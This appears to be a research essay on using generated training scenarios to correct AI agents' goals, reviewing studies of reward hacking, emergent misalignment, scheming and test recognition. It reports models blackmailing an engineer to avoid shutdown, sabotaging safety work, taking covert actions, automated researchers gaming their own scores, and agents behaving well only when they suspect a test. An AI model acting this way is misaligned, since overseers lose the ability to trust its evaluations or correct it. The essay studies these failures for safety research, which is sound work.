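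4. **Select by regret under the trusted verdict.** Run the agent several times on each scenario, and compare it with a stronger model or with the same agent after a hint that states the intention. Train on the scenarios with the largest gaps, using the trusted verdict as the reward. People should regularly inspect the top of the buffer, because that is where grading errors accumulate. They should also look at why the agent failed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones isn't necessarily cheating, since it may just contain an honest mistake. Its researchers therefore have a monitor read the program along with both sets of tests.

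5. **Keep some proxies out of training.** A developer might train against stored answers and special treatment of file names, and reserve the editing of test files for the final evaluation. It isn't enough to hold back a few scenarios for each proxy, because the agent could pass them by avoiding only the shortcuts it has already met. The reserved scenarios should also look like ordinary work, in case the agent has learned to recognize tests.

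## Judge whether scenario training has changed the agent's goal

A researcher can test a trained mouse by putting the cheese somewhere new and watching where the mouse goes. A language-model agent trained on generated scenarios is harder to test. A low failure rate on scenarios like those in training could mean that the agent learned the intended goal, or that it learned to behave well only in such scenarios. The closest evidence comes from studies that trained language models against known kinds of misbehaviour and then tested them on something different.

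### Safety training that covered chat but not tools

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the grading, and then trained it on coding tasks where such exploits worked. The model learned to use them. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety work, as Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026).

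MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites the failure of chat-only training as a reason to doubt that good behaviour carries over once a model has tools. Training on chat prompts can't penalize a model that misbehaves only with tools, just as a maze generator that can't move the cheese can't penalize an agent that has learned to go to the cheese's fixed position instead of to the cheese.

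*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap behind a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In a fictional scenario, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers added tool definitions and more varied instructions to some training scenarios but left the users' requests unchanged. The model then improved somewhat faster on agentic tests, even though the added tools were never useful for the task.

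They also tried training on scenarios very similar to the tests. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of *honeypots*, scenarios that give the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Using transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

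Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included honeypots, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

A smaller dataset worked better. In its conversations, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, instead of facing one itself. About 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the honeypot tests as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots, and the resulting model did better on an automated audit. A level curriculum whose adversary finds one high-regret honeypot and writes variations on it would produce something like the less effective dataset.

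Even tests on varied questions can miss misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* describes a GPT-4o model trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. But when a prompt about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Other models, trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, could pass the standard questions but misbehave when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A developer who suspects that earlier training was faulty should therefore include cues from that training in the tests.

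### How far the improvement carries

In 2026, several groups automated the production of training material, whereas automation had previously been more common for tests. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) generates simulated environments with ordinary tasks and then adds risks to them, so an agent can practise with and without an attack. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent that finetunes other models to reduce failures such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

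Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also automated the search for training methods, targeting ten failures that included deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small open model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods used text the small model had written itself. For example, nearly all the methods against sycophancy had the model write answers that didn't give in to the user's mistaken belief, then trained it on those answers.

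The researchers scored the agents on three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which encourages methods that work on every test. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is about 27%, but the geometric mean is zero.

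Each failure also had a test that the agents never saw. On these hidden tests, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced nearly all of the failures in Petri, an automated audit that simulates adversarial situations over several turns. But when the agents optimized a single test, the improvement didn't generalize, which is further evidence that variety matters.

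But the hidden tests measured the same failures as the public ones. The researchers trained a model against sycophancy and then tested it for sycophancy, so the results don't show that the training would remove a wrong goal that nobody had identified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. Researchers also keep finding new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in leading models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

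The automated researchers themselves sometimes pursued a proxy, their own score. A monitor and a follow-up review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the researchers resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in ten they built training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the methods reported as successful came from these attempts.

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios that look more like distinguishing levels. A single model writes dilemmas, judges the answers and learns from them, guided by a written specification of how it should behave. The dilemmas come in pairs that differ in one fact that changes what the agent should do, such as whether it has authorization. The system keeps a pair only if the model's answer to at least one of the dilemmas fails the grading criteria.

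The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on these dilemmas, all single-turn chats. They then tested it as an email agent that was about to be replaced and could resort to blackmail, leaks or letting someone die. The average rate of misbehaviour fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

Most of that drop didn't depend on the carefully constructed dilemmas. A comparison model trained on a similar number of plainer prompts, with the same specification guiding its answers, misbehaved in 11.6% of cases. The improvement also depended heavily on the model reasoning before it acted. With reasoning switched off, training still reduced misbehaviour, but much less, from 84.0% to 38.4%. Because the same model wrote the dilemmas and judged the answers, any misunderstanding of the specification could affect both.

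Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI provide the best evidence that improvement can spread beyond the situations in training. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with generated conversations that called for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model that received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone, this model did better on 44 of 53 independently constructed tests and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

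In one variation, the new conversations were all about health. The model trained on them still beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of whether models avoid cheating at impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.400 and the comparison model scored 0.136.

Another variation kept the original mix of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the intended traits had significantly improved results on seven. The conversations were the same, so the improvement must have come from the reward, as the coding agent example would suggest.

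### When good behaviour depends on being tested

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train models not to take *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against such behaviour. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

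However, the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues added or removed such remarks to see whether they affected the models' behavior. Models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't, so the researchers couldn't rule out that test recognition explained part of the drop in covert actions.

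The hardest proxy to correct is probably "behave well when the situation looks like training or a test". Suppose every training scenario contains a clue that real work lacks, such as an unusually tidy set of files. An agent that behaves well only when it notices the clue earns full reward in every scenario, just as the corner-seeking mouse does when the cheese can't move. If the agent can tell all of the generator's scenarios from real use, none of them can separate this proxy from the intended goal. A trusted verdict doesn't help either, because the agent does behave well in those scenarios.

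In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) show that when all training is monitored, it can strengthen a habit of complying only when watched, at least in models that already have certain traits. They class this habit as goal misgeneralization.

A curriculum may be able to correct an agent's goal if the agent sometimes mistakes a scenario for real use. If this happens in one scenario out of 200, the agent will misbehave in about 50 of 10,000 scenarios. Those 50 have high regret, so the adversary can select them and write variations. The agent can then reduce its regret either by behaving well in situations that seem real or by learning to recognize the 50 scenarios as tests. Training rewards both equally, so a curriculum could make the agent better at spotting tests. A developer would have to measure test recognition throughout training to know which was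 happening.

### Measuring test recognition

The usual way to check whether an agent recognizes tests is to have another language model search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives only a lower bound on recognition, citing the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Counting only the unprompted remarks would have suggested that recognition had fallen.

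Asking the model whether it recognized a test may prompt a suspicion it didn't have during the task, so researchers have tried to detect this recognition from the model's activations instead. To check whether this works, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from its activations whether the sign would appear, using ten simple classifiers, 22 readouts that translate activations into likely words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods was consistently better than chance.

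The experiment mainly covered obvious tests. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 0.2% of the agentic blackmail and sabotage scenarios. Detecting suspicion in a realistic agentic task might be even harder. The methods were also developed on the original model, before it learned to use the sign, so they may not have transferred fully to the trained model.

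### Making scenarios harder to recognize

One way to address the problem is to make the scenarios more realistic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) runs test scenarios and real deployment tasks through the same simulation software, in both an open-source and an improved version. If a model can no longer distinguish the two, the software isn't revealing the test, but the task itself may still reveal it. Many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a model could reasonably infer that it is being tested, however realistic the details are. Realism therefore helps most with work that agents already do.

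Another reply is to use material from real deployments. Jagadeesh and colleagues used production data, with privacy protections, in 16 of their 53 tests. The trained model was better on 14 of the 16, so the improvement wasn't limited to artificial tests. But the average gain on these tests was 3.6 percentage points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. This gap is what one would expect if test recognition had inflated the results, but it doesn't prove that, because the two groups of tests differ in other ways. The researchers don't claim to have ruled it out.

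Even conversations from real deployment can look like tests, because users sometimes try out jailbreaks on a model. Real data also can't show how an agent would behave on tasks that nobody has given it yet.

Another reply is to change the model so that it treats a test as real use. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues in which a model had learned to add certain annotations to its Python code only during tests. Steering its activations towards deployment made it add them less often. But in another study the effects of steering varied in size and direction from model to model, and in a third, adding or removing written remarks about tests had little effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

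A developer could also make this kind of change during training, as a form of latent adversarial training. An adversary would suppress the agent's internal signal that it is in a test, and the agent would learn to behave well anyway. This suits the method better than moving the cheese did, because the agent should behave equally well whether or not it is being tested. The desired output can therefore stay the same when the adversary alters the signal. Finding the signal is difficult, given how poorly the available methods predicted the section sign.

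### What a convincing test needs

Before claiming that training has corrected an agent's goal, a developer needs to rule out several other explanations for the improved behaviour. Showing that training has failed to correct the goal requires fewer checks. For example, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model still misbehaved in agentic tasks, which was enough to show that chat-only training had not corrected it.

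The developer should *withhold some proxies from training* and test for them afterwards. Jagadeesh and colleagues' health-only training comes closest to this, because its tests covered other domains and quite different failures, such as cheating on code. Kutasov and colleagues partly do this with their advice conversations, which never put the assistant in the kind of dilemma it later faced. Schoen and colleagues tested on unfamiliar tasks but still looked for covert actions. Chen and colleagues included every failure in training and withheld only a test for each.

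The developer also needs *a capability check*, because an agent that can no longer use its tools, or that refuses every request, will also stop misbehaving. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered performance in general knowledge, maths or following instructions. Zhang and colleagues used a more direct test, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that need the same tools. Their trained model scored 76.7 on the harmless requests, compared with 76.6 for the original.

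Jagadeesh and colleagues found no loss of ability on four benchmarks, but their trained model refused more often on the alignment tests (23.9%, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model). When they looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trained model was still better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals alone can't explain its improvement.

*A baseline trained on equally many ordinary scenarios* shows whether the special scenarios were necessary. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained such a baseline, and their experiment with a different reward also isolates the reward's contribution. The baseline in the SIGMA study had a similar number of prompts, but these were also about safety, so the comparison measures the benefit of better dilemmas over plainer ones. Chen and colleagues compare their methods mainly with the untrained model, so it is unclear how much an equal amount of ordinary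 training would have helped. To show that a level curriculum is responsible, a developer would also need a baseline trained on scenarios that the same generator wrote but chosen at random instead of by regret, which none of these studies has.

Finally, the developer should *measure test recognition* before and after training, both by counting the model's unprompted remarks about being tested and by asking it whether it thinks it is being tested. Ideally, the developer should also change the recognition and see whether the behaviour changes with it, as Schoen and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased test recognition, but only in some experiments with larger models. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% in an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%.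 The production data in Jagadeesh and colleagues' tests is only indirectly reassuring, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question to future work.

No study here meets all four requirements. Jagadeesh and colleagues' health-only experiment comes closest. Researchers could extend it by directly measuring and altering whether the trained model and the comparison model recognize that they are being tested.
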